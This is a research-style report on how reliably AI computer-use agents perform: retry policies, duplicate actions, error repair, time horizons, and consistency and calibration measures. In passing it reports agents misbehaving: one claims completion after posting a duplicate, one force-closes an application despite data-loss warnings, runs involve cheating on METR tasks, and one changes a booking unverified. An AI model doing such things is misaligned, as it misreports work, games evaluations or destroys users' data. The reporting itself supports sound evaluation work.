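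| Agent | Original request, one attempt | Clearer request, one attempt | Up to five retries, told only of the failure | Up to five retries, told what was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in Agent S3 | 57.6% | 68.1% | 64.5% | 73.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.1% | 73.2% | 77.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 55.5% | 62.3% | 72.7% |

Bare retries raised Claude's score by only 3.0 points and GPT-5's by 6.9, even though the benchmark's own grader decided when to retry. Fresh runs would probably have done better. If ten fresh runs of GPT-5 solve about 78% of tasks at least once, six should solve at least about 69%, because each extra run adds less than the one before. One likely reason is that an agent that knows about its earlier attempt tends to interpret the task the same way again.

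A clearer request helped GPT-5 more than five bare retries did. The two helped Claude equally, while Kimi, the least consistent of the three, gained more from the retries. Specific feedback helped every agent most, raising the share of tasks that Kimi completed in all three repeats from 35.7% to 63.4%.

These gains are probably larger than a deployed system would see. The simulated user drew on the benchmark's evaluation signals and was told to name the exact values, file names or formats that were wrong. The clearer requests also came from the grading scripts. For example, one original request was to add Yann LeCun's Google Scholar entry to a spreadsheet. The clearer version listed the six columns to fill and explained which publication counted as the top one.

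A real user who knows what the finished spreadsheet should look like could supply the same details. Writing them into the request takes a few minutes once, whereas feedback on failures requires someone to inspect each failed attempt. It therefore makes sense to improve the request before adding retries.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CUADebug*, also found that retries succeeded more often when the agent had new information. They took 144 OSWorld runs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed and restarted each one just before the mistake that human annotators identified as the cause. With only the history of the earlier steps, the agent completed 13.9% of the tasks. With an AI-written diagnosis and notes from earlier failures, it completed 29.9%, close to the 31.9% it reached with a human diagnosis. The prompts also differed in format, so the diagnosis may not explain the whole gain.

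With the diagnosis, each run used slightly more tokens, but the input per recovered task fell from about 2.0 million tokens to 1.1 million. About 70% of the failures were still not recovered, and the researchers could return to the moment before the mistake only because they could replay the machine's earlier state.

### When the first attempt has already taken effect

Suppose the agent in the first example pays invoices, and each attempt ends with a payment. The verifier rejects 27.5 of every 100 first attempts. Of these, 24 are wrong payments, and a retry does not recover the money. The other 3.5 are correct payments, and a retry pays those suppliers twice. If the verifier accepted correct results at VeriCUA's rate of 71.3%, about 20 of every 100 first attempts would be correct payments at risk of duplication.

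Duplicates can also come from retrying a single action within a task. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish an announcement on LinkedIn and the request timed out. The agent checked the list of recent posts and then published again. The first post went through late, so the announcement appeared twice, and the agent reported the job as complete. In another run, GPT-5.4-mini received a server error after sending an email, assumed the email had not gone out, and sent it again.

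The usual protection is an idempotency key, a label that the agent's software sends with a request so that the receiving system can detect a repeat and ignore it. In a third run from the same study, Claude Opus 5.5 had attached such a key to a Mastodon post, so retrying without a check was safe. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time window. Where the receiving system doesn't support keys, the software retries only after a verifier confirms that the action hasn't already succeeded. This leaves a short period in which a delayed action can still produce a duplicate, as happened on LinkedIn.

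A key built from an action's content prevents duplicates more reliably when the same request is resent than when the agent retries the whole task. If the agent starts again and words the email differently, the key changes, and the mail system treats the email as a new message. For whole-task retries, a key tied to the job, such as the invoice number, is safer.

Checking the agent's work before anything takes effect is safer still. *Fara-1.5* (2026), which describes a system for training computer-use agents, uses the idea of a critical point, a step at which the agent should stop and consult the user. One of the system's verifiers rejects any run that passes such a point without approval. Another compares a test database before and after the run to check that the intended change, and nothing else, took place. A company could apply both ideas to payments by letting the agent draft each payment,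 with as many retries as it needs, and releasing the money once, after the draft passes the check. At-least-once success is a better guide to that arrangement because discarding a draft restores the starting point.

### What a retry result should disclose

Published scores often omit information needed to interpret them. On the official OSWorld leaderboard, Agent S3's best-of-ten entry lists one run, which is accurate for the test as a whole, but the agent attempted each task ten times. A vendor that quotes a success rate with retries should state the maximum number of attempts, the average number used, and the stopping rule, including what happens to a task when the attempts run out.

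The most important detail is what verified the attempts and whether it had access to the answer. If the benchmark's grader decided when to stop retrying, the score is an upper limit on what a buyer can expect from the same number of attempts. If a separate verifier decided, the vendor should publish how often that verifier accepts wrong results and rejects correct ones, measured on the agent's own runs.

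A buyer also needs to know what the test restored between attempts. If the system returned to a clean snapshot each time, its score applies to drafts and work on copies of files, but not to payments or messages. The reported cost and time should cover every attempt and check, including discarded attempts.

Finally, a single success rate doesn't show what happened to the other tasks. In the example with easy and hard tasks, a limit of three attempts gives about 850 correct results per 1,000 tasks, 100 wrong results that the verifier accepted, and 50 tasks that go to a person. Another system could produce 850 correct results but pass the other 150 tasks to a person. Both would have a success rate of 85%, but only the first would put 100 undetected errors into the company's records.

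## How agents make, notice and repair errors

When an agent makes a mistake on a job that takes hours, repairing it and carrying on usually takes less time than starting again, and some jobs allow only one attempt.

Suppose that at each step an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake that would ruin the result. Claude Opus 4.7 took about 300 steps on the average OSWorld 2.0 task. Over 300 steps, the agent avoids every such mistake 0.99^300 of the time, or about 5%. If it repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and its success rate rises to 0.999^300, or 74%. In general,

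success rate = (1 − e(1 − r))^n

where e is the chance of a fatal mistake at each step, r is the share of mistakes the agent repairs, and n is the number of steps. The table shows the results for e = 1%.

| Share of mistakes repaired | Success over 30 steps | Success over 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 5% |
| 50% | 86% | 22% |
| 90% | 97% | 74% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 97% |

Agents average about 30 steps on the original OSWorld. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps and never repairs any can still score 74% on tasks of that length, so a short test is a poor measure of an agent's ability to recover. On 300-step tasks, the same agent would almost always fail. It would have to repair 96.5% of its mistakes to succeed 90% of the time.

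### Half-lives and time horizons

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied similar arithmetic to time. In Ord's model, an agent runs a constant risk of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length:

success rate = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the time a person would need for the task, and h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Ord found that this model fitted a set of research and engineering tasks well. This may be because longer tasks contain more subtasks, and failing any one means failing the whole task.

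The data came from METR. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, on which the agent should succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the same measure for an 80% success rate. People often misread both as the length of time an agent can work unattended.

Under Ord's model, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it was between a quarter and a sixth. The agents therefore failed on fairly short tasks more often than a constant risk per minute would predict. METR fits a different curve, which METR (2026) expresses as

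horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The choice of curve matters most at the success rates that unattended work requires. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, Ord's model puts the 99% horizon at about 35 minutes. METR's formula puts it at about 24 minutes if the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and at about 6 minutes if it is a sixth. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

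Horizons have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update shows GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task agents can complete doubles every 3.6 months. If that week is a 50% horizon and the 2025 ratio between 80% and 50% horizons still holds, Astra's 80% horizon is roughly one working day.

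The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. How METR counts cheating can change a horizon even more. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

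Horizons may also be much shorter on ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents do worse on messier tasks. An organisation can use the trend to decide when to repeat a trial, but shouldn't use a published horizon to decide how long a job to give an agent.

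### When one step affects the next

The formula for 300 steps assumes that every step carries the same risk regardless of earlier steps, but repeated runs show that this can't fully explain why agents fail. METR tested a GPT-5 agent whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, running it several times on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If bad luck at individual steps caused most failures, more tasks would have had mixed results. An agent that misunderstands a request will probably make many related mistakes, which taking more care over each click won't prevent.

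Risk doesn't rise evenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. For longer tasks, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take.

Ord has since revised the constant-risk model and now thinks that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026). Zhao shows that a curve of success against task length cannot establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half the tasks and 5 hours on the other half. It completes 56% of one-hour tasks. If the risk were constant and the same for every task, it would complete 10% of four-hour tasks, but it completes 29%. The risk appears to fall, although it is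 constant within every task, because nearly all the successes at four hours are on the easier kind.

Running each task several times can help show whether the risk of failure changes during a task. If the risk per minute is constant within each task, an agent is as likely to succeed four times in a row on a one-hour task as once on a four-hour task with the same risk per minute. The 50% horizon for a single success should then be four times as long as the 50% horizon for four successes in a row. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times as long, which in Zhao's model implies that the risk rises during a task.

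This conclusion holds only if the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a similar assumption in four experiments with two open models, comparing short and long versions of the same step-by-step task. When the task had twice as many steps, the models were less accurate even on the early steps that both versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt appeared to be the largest cause. It therefore remains uncertain how risk changes within a real task, but the experiments are a reason not to predict performance on long tasks by multiplying error rates from short ones.

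A model that has its own past errors in its context tends to make more of them, an effect that *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. Telling the model to check its work did not fully remove the effect. Keeping only the most recent turns in context helped considerably, but that works only when the model doesn't need earlier information. An agent filing an expense claim, for example, would lose the account codes it had read at the start. Even after an agent repairs a file, it may still be more likely to make further errors, because the record of the mistake stays in its context.

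### Noticing that something went wrong

To recover from a mistake, an agent has to notice it, find the cause, undo its effects and continue the task correctly. Failure in any of these parts can ruin the repair. If an agent manages each part 90% of the time, it repairs only 66% of its mistakes, and its success rate in the 300-step example is 36%. To repair 90% of its mistakes, it would have to manage each part about 97% of the time.

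Dong and colleagues' audit of 150 failed runs suggests that agents often fail at the first part. The team classified the 122 genuine failures by the earliest mistake that made each run fail.

| Type of failure | Runs | Share | Most common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 43 | 35.2% | Returning to a plan that cannot work (20 runs) |
| Execution | 17 | 13.9% | Choosing the wrong place or control on the screen (9 runs) |
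| Verification | 48 | 39.3% | Repeating an action that has no effect (36 runs) |
| Other or unclear | 14 | 11.5% | |

In one run, an agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Agents got stuck in some form of repetition in 56 of the 122 runs (46%). Dong and colleagues suggest that a simple program, rather than another AI model, could flag repeated actions that leave the screen unchanged. They have not tested this, and the program would have to allow for pages that are still loading.

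The exact percentages for each cause are less certain than the verdicts on whether a run was a genuine failure. The two AI models that labelled the runs agreed only moderately on the causes, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They scored 0.71 on the verdicts.

Agents also devote little effort to correcting errors. *OSWorld 2.0* divided runs into five-step windows and classified the activity in each. Recovery and repair together made up less than 7% of every model's steps, and about 5% for Claude Opus 4.7, or roughly 16 steps in a run of 318. Because these agents left most of their tasks unfinished, the low share does not suggest that they made few mistakes. A higher share did not guarantee success either, since MiniMax M3 had the highest and completed under 5% of the tasks.

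Yuan and colleagues concluded that noticing a problem does not reliably change an agent's plan. One agent working on an audio task saw that the computer had only 398 MB of disk space left, then downloaded 372 MB of audio files. In a purchasing task, new messages changed the budget and the approved suppliers, but agents often kept decisions they had made under the old rules.

### Finding the cause

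A mistake often becomes visible long after the agent makes it. For example, an agent might select the wrong column early on and discover only at the end that its chart is wrong. Changing the chart's title or colours would not fix the mistake.

In their CUADebug study, Zhang and colleagues measured how well AI models find the original mistake. Human annotators reviewed 204 failed OSWorld runs and identified the earliest step that had introduced the fatal error. Two annotators chose the same step in 85.8% of cases before discussing them, so the cause was usually clear to a person. In 110 of the runs, the agent made a mistake of reasoning or control, such as dropping a requirement or misjudging progress, rather than misreading the screen or clicking in the wrong place.

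The AI models were much worse at this. In one comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed 144 failed runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. When it received the whole record at once, it identified both the exact step and the exact type of error in 11.1% of the runs. This rose to 19.4% when it could choose which steps to inspect and compare the screenshots before and after each one. The step it picked was within two steps of the mistake in 47.9% of the runs.

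Although imperfect, these diagnoses roughly doubled the success rate of restarted runs, as the previous section described, even when a version of the AI debugger chose the restart point itself (28.5%). A rough location for the error and a sensible correction may often be enough to help.

But when the agent diagnosed its own failure, it completed only 15.3% of the tasks, barely more than the 13.9% it completed with no diagnosis. In a second experiment, it completed 13.9% with its own diagnosis, 12.5% with none and 25.7% with the AI debugger that had notes from earlier failures. Although the prompts differed in format, these results suggest that an organisation would gain more from a separate debugger than from asking the agent to diagnose its own mistakes.

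### Returning to a good state

Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, built a test called ReTRACE to find out whether agents can undo the effects of a mistake. It works as follows:

1. An agent completes a task, and the researchers replay its recorded actions several times. They keep the run only if every replay succeeds, so that a later failure is unlikely to come from the computer behaving differently.
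2. They choose a point partway through the run as the target state. They replay the actions up to that point, then have a model take one or more wrong actions. The benchmark's grader confirms that the computer is now in an erroneous state.
3. The agent takes over and has up to 1, 3 or 10 steps to return to the target state.
4. The researchers replay the rest of the original actions. If these still complete the task, and the screen had matched the target before the replay began, the recovery counts as a success.

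The replay can reveal damage that a screenshot misses. For example, an agent might close a settings window so that the screen looks right, but leave a setting changed. If that setting affects the task, replaying the original actions will no longer produce the right result.

Bang and colleagues tested five agents on OSWorld and WindowsAgentArena, a similar benchmark for Windows. In the first condition, each agent continued the task from an erroneous state. The agents rarely returned to the target state, and EvoCUA-32B, the strongest open-weight agent in the study, did so less than 1% of the time on average. The agents' written reasoning suggested that they seldom tried.

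In the second condition, the researchers explicitly asked the models to recover and gave them a screenshot of the target state. The average recovery rate rose by 17.86 percentage points. General-purpose models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 improved most. Models trained specifically for computer use improved much less, possibly because they had trained mostly on runs that moved steadily towards a goal, with few examples of going back.

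The grading method also has a weakness. In a comparison with human judgements, ReTRACE won only 54% of the time against simply asking GPT-5.4 whether the recovery had succeeded. The human judges agreed with each other in 82% of cases.

A more basic objection is that an agent can repair a mistake without returning to an earlier state. If it types the wrong date into a form, deletes it and types the right one, the form is correct, but the target state was an empty field. When the researchers replay the original typing, the date could appear twice, and the test would record a failure. The very low rates in the first condition therefore show how rarely agents return to an earlier state, and agents may fix their mistakes more often than that.

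The second condition also makes recovery easier than it would be in real use, because no one tells a deployed agent that it has made a mistake or shows it a picture of the state it should restore. The 17.86-point gain shows that agents can undo some mistakes when someone else has already noticed and located them.

### Continuing after a repair

Bang and colleagues then added the recovery method to complete OSWorld runs, with two runs of the benchmark in each condition.

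| Agent | Without added recovery | With added recovery | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.27% ± 0.70 | 71.81% ± 1.51 | +1.54 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.76% ± 0.64 | 41.56% ± 4.14 | +2.80 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.88% ± 4.39 | 51.55% ± 2.54 | −3.33 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.25% ± 1.55 | 15.74% ± 0.65 | −1.51 |

The two models better at recovery gained slightly, and the two worse at it lost slightly. The error ranges overlap for all four, so two runs are too few to show that any of these changes is real. The pattern is still plausible, because a failed repair can leave the computer in a worse state than the original mistake did.

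One agent was supposed to select some text and then right-align it. After an imperfect recovery, the mouse pointer was already over the alignment button, so the agent clicked it without selecting the text. Another agent tried to scroll through a list of fonts that a terminal window had covered.

The clearest gain came from a separate test of Qwen3.5-9B, with three runs in each condition. Its score rose from 39.38% ± 1.17 to 44.26% ± 1.90 when the recovery prompt included the history only up to the target state, but to just 40.49% when the prompt also included the steps that led to the mistake. This fits the finding that models do worse when their own errors are in the prompt, but 44.26% was the best result among several variants and may be partly due to chance.

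Zhang and colleagues also found that the agent often failed a task even after repairing the mistake that had caused its first failure. With a human diagnosis, it fixed that mistake in 75 of 144 runs but completed the task in only 46, so at least 29 runs failed despite the repair. An agent can usually fail at more than one point in a long task, so repairing a single error raises the success rate less than one might expect.

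### Measuring clean repairs

None of these studies measures the repair rate r in the formula at the start of this section. Dong et al. and Zhang et al. examined only failed runs, so they could not count mistakes that agents repaired in successful runs. ReTRACE measures whether agents return to an earlier state, which is a narrower ability than repairing errors.

A more useful measure would be the clean repair rate: the share of errors that the agent notices and repairs, in time and without unwanted side effects. A repair is in time if it comes before the error affects anyone outside the task. Suppose a trial finds 200 errors, with these results:

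| Stage | Errors remaining | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 200 | |
| Noticed | 140 | 60 |
| Repaired in time | 100 | 40 |
| Repaired with no side effects | 90 | 10 |

The clean repair rate is 90 / 200, or 45%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 38% to 52%. The breakdown is also useful for deciding what to improve in the system. The agent never noticed 60 of the errors, so better monitoring could help more than a better undo function.

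The trial should include both natural and injected errors. Natural errors resemble those the agent will make in use, but people have to find them by reviewing the logs, including those of successful runs. Testers know exactly what an injected error is and when it occurred, but the agent may find it easier or harder to notice than its own mistakes. Testers should report the rates for natural and injected errors separately.

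Graders should accept any repair that produces the right result, whether the agent undid its steps or corrected the work in place. They also need to compare the changes to the computer's files and records with those the task called for. In one OSWorld 2.0 run, an agent met an unexpected prompt, repeatedly forced LibreOffice to close and ignored the warnings about recovering documents. Forcing the program to close may remove the prompt, but it can also destroy unsaved work.

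The trial should also record false alarms, in which the agent "repairs" something that was already correct. An agent that undoes half its work to be safe could have a high repair rate and still be useless.

### Two agents with the same success rate

In the formula, the error rate e and the repair rate r affect success only through the product e(1 − r), so two very different agents can get the same score. Suppose Agent C makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps and never repairs one, while Agent D makes a mistake on 1% of steps and repairs 90% of its mistakes. If any unrepaired mistake is fatal, both agents succeed on 74% of 300-step tasks.

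Agents C and D are about equally useful for work that the agent can fully undo, such as editing a copy of a spreadsheet. Agent D makes an average of three serious mistakes per job, compared with 0.3 for Agent C, so it will probably take longer and cost more to run, but its final results are just as good.

The difference is much larger if some steps are irreversible. Suppose 20 of the 300 steps send a message or make a payment, and a mistake on any of them is permanent.

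| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Success when every step is reversible | 74% | 74% |
| Success with 20 irreversible steps | 74% | 62% |
| Jobs with at least one irreversible mistake | 2% | 18% |

Agent D's success rate falls by only 12 points, but it makes permanent mistakes in about nine times as many jobs. A grader that checks only the final state could easily miss this difference.

Agent D also depends more on feedback from its environment. If a company's own software gives it less feedback, so that it repairs 80% of its mistakes instead of 90%, its success rate on fully reversible work falls from 74% to 55%. Agent C's rate stays the same because it does not rely on repair.

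But Agent C is not always the safer choice, because some problems come from outside, such as a tool that fails or a colleague who changes a file. If each job included one such problem and the agent had to repair it to succeed, Agent C would fail every time. Agent D would still complete about two thirds of the reversible jobs, assuming it repaired these problems as often as its own mistakes.

An organisation can find out which kind of agent it has by counting the corrected mistakes in a sample of successful runs. If there are many, the organisation should require a separate check before any irreversible action, even when the agent makes only one attempt.

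## Changed conditions, warning signs and the severity of failure

Agents C and D have the same success rate, but one of them does permanent damage in nine times as many jobs. An average success rate doesn't show how bad an agent's failures are. It also doesn't show whether the agent still succeeds when someone words the request differently or a tool changes its output format, or whether the agent's stated confidence gives any warning of failure.

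Rabanser and colleagues designed a framework to measure these properties. They looked at what aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and other safety-critical industries demand of a reliable system, and found four recurring requirements. Consistency means the system behaves the same way when it repeats a job under the same conditions, and robustness means it keeps working when conditions change. Predictability means users can tell when the system is likely to fail. Safety, in the team's narrow sense, means the system does limited harm when something goes wrong.

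### Twelve measures and one overall score

The framework has twelve measures, each scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. An agent that passes all five runs of a task, or fails all five, scores 1 on it. An agent that passes four scores 0.36, and one that passes three scores 0.04. With so few runs, the measure flatters erratic agents. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each run would average 0.2 over five runs, though its true consistency is 0. Three further measures compare the kinds of action an agent takes on each run, their order, and the time and money it uses.

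Older figures for outcome consistency are too low. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported scores of 30% to 75% in *New Paper*, using a formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results. The study's public dashboard, Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, includes an explanation of the correction and now lists scores of 55% to 87%.

Robustness is a ratio, with a maximum of 1:

accuracy under changed conditions / accuracy under normal conditions

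Accuracy here means the average success rate. An agent that drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75 (60 divided by 80). The team calculates this ratio separately for tool faults, for altered data formats and tool interfaces, and for reworded requests.

For predictability, the researchers ask the agent after each task how confident it is in its result. Calibration measures whether the stated percentages are accurate, so that an agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. To calculate it, the researchers sort the results into groups by stated confidence:

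calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |y_b − c_b|

Here N is the number of results, n_b is the number in group b, y_b is the share of that group that succeeded, and c_b is the group's average confidence.

Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. It is the share of all success-failure pairs in which the agent was more confident in the success, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score, which reflects both properties, is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result, counted as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

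The safety score combines the frequency of rule violations with their severity:

safety = 1 − v × w

where v is the share of tasks with a violation and w is the average severity of the worst violation in each of those tasks. The severity weights are 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high, so v × w is the expected severity per task. A successful task can still contain a violation, for example if an airline agent changes the right booking without checking who the customer is.

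The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, where predictability is measured by the Brier score alone. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide a rare disaster.

### Fifteen agents on two benchmarks

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA, which has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that have no known grading errors. Their protocol was to run each task five times, with randomness set to the minimum on models that allowed it.

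The researchers then changed the conditions in three tests. In the first, GPT-4o rewrote each request in five ways that imitate real typing, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments. In the second, tools returned the same information in a different form, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". In the third, the test software injected faults, including timeouts and server errors, into 20% of tool calls. GPT-4o also read the records of the runs to find rule violations and judge their severity.

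The table compares two OpenAI models released about four months apart. The τ-bench figures come from Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and the GAIA figures come from the dashboard's *Benchmark* page.

| | GPT-5.2, GAIA | GPT-5.5, GAIA | GPT-5.2, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33.2% | 62.8% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
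| Outcome consistency | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to new formats | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Overall reliability | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

On GAIA, accuracy nearly doubled between the two models, while outcome consistency barely changed. Calibration improved on both benchmarks, but discrimination improved only on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues found broadly the same pattern across the 15 models. They also found that agents tend to take the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

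### Broken tools, reworded requests and software updates

Tool faults did little damage. On GAIA, all but one of the 15 agents (GPT-5.2) kept at least 95% of their accuracy. But the test was much milder than a 20% fault rate suggests. According to the paper's pseudocode, the test software retried each faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so about 2% of calls returned a fault to the agent. Only a tenth of those faults were incomplete, malformed or empty responses, which an agent might mistake for real data. The results are weak evidence of how agents would cope with a tool that stops working for an hour or returns half a customer's records.

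Rewording did more harm, at least on GAIA, where agents kept between 66% and 100% of their accuracy. Even the agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA kept only 77%, so its accuracy fell from 68.5% to about 53%. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little accuracy. An airline agent has only a few valid ways to change a booking, so a slight misreading is less likely to make it choose the wrong action, whereas in an open-ended web search the same misreading can send an agent to different pages.

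Some of the lost accuracy may come from the rewording itself. One example in the paper is a question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. GPT-4o reworded it as a question about the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the city. Another rewrite could just as easily drop a detail that the agent needs. An organisation can avoid this problem by testing an agent on several real requests for the same job, each written by a different member of staff.

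Updates to the scaffold can matter even more than wording. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, tested agents on CORE-Bench, which asks them to reproduce published research results by running the original code. GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher with version 0.122 of Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line scaffold, than with the newer version 0.130.0. With the newer version, the agent ran about two thirds as many commands and produced a quarter as much output.

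Changing the scaffold can have an even larger effect. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in Codex CLI and 51.3% in a scaffold called CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% in CORE-Agent and 92.3% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold per benchmark, so their reliability scores could also change considerably with a different scaffold.

Changing the subject of the tasks made little difference in this test. Nadgir and colleagues gave 12 Codex CLI agents 19 tasks, mostly from fields outside the main test, such as physics and engineering. The agents scored between 84% and 100%, similar to their scores on the main test. The new subjects did less harm than a new version of the scaffold did to GPT-5.1. An organisation should repeat its own trial whenever it updates the model, the scaffold or a tool the agent uses.

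### Whether confidence warns of failure

An agent can be better calibrated than another but worse at distinguishing its successes from its failures. Suppose two agents each complete 80 of 100 tasks. Agent E always reports 80% confidence, while Agent F reports 40% when it succeeds and 20% when it fails.

| | Agent E | Agent F |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
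| Brier score | 0.84 | 0.70 |

Agent E is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the 20 failures. Agent F's percentages are badly wrong, yet a person who checked every result below 30% would find all 20 failures without checking any successes. An organisation that sends doubtful cases to a person therefore needs good discrimination, and it can correct poor calibration by comparing past confidence with past results. Agent E has the better Brier score, so the framework's overall score can be better for the agent that gives no useful warning.

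Real agents are often more like Agent E. The most accurate of the 15 agents averaged 80.0% success across the two benchmarks, but its discrimination was only 0.54, close to chance. On τ-bench, the agents were generally overconfident, and for most of them, keeping only the most confident results was no better than choosing results at random.

On CORE-Bench, the agents were instead underconfident. Nadgir and colleagues ran five OpenAI models in Codex CLI, with five extra runs for each. The agents passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32.1%. No agent's confidence distinguished successes from failures better than chance. An organisation that had people check every result below 50% confidence would have reviewed most of the work, although only 7% of the runs failed.

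On CORE-Bench, agents' confidence fell as the number of failed commands rose, although failed commands had no correlation with failure at the task. Coding agents often meet an error, fix it and carry on. Rabanser and colleagues' confidence prompts for GAIA and τ-bench both ask agents to consider whether they encountered errors. If the CORE-Bench prompt was similar, it may have led agents to report lower confidence because of errors they had already fixed.

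The same kind of self-assessment was too high on one benchmark and too low on another, so a confidence threshold that works for one job may fail on another. An organisation has to set the threshold using results from its own work.

### Does capability bring reliability?

Two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as Agents A and B did, so agents need reliability tests as well as accuracy scores. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect agent would not need separate reliability tests, because it would always be consistent and could truthfully report complete confidence. They consider this irrelevant to current agents, which are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and expect it to remain so because researchers keep building harder benchmarks.

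We can calculate the minimum consistency that an agent's capability guarantees. If its average success rate is p, its outcome consistency must be at least (2p − 1)², for the same reason that every-time success has a lower bound.

| Average success rate | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.96 |

An agent that scores 80% may fail the same tasks on every run or different ones each time, but a score of 99% leaves little room for such variation. Some agents have reached that level on narrow work, such as Claude Fable 5, which scored 99.4% on the Japanese telecom tasks. But a high average does not guarantee that an agent's confidence will distinguish its successes from its failures, or limit the harm from the failures that remain.

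Across the 15 agents on the dashboard, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. This seems to support the view that capability brings reliability, but accuracy correlates much less strongly with consistency (0.54) and robustness (0.31) than with the Brier score (0.93).

The Brier score can also rise with accuracy even if the agent gets no better at judging its own work. An agent that always reports 95% confidence scores 0.28 if it succeeds on 20% of tasks and 0.82 if it succeeds on 80%. The Brier score makes up a third of the overall score, although Rabanser and colleagues intended their measures to be independent of accuracy. The 0.92 correlation therefore overstates how much other kinds of reliability improve with capability.

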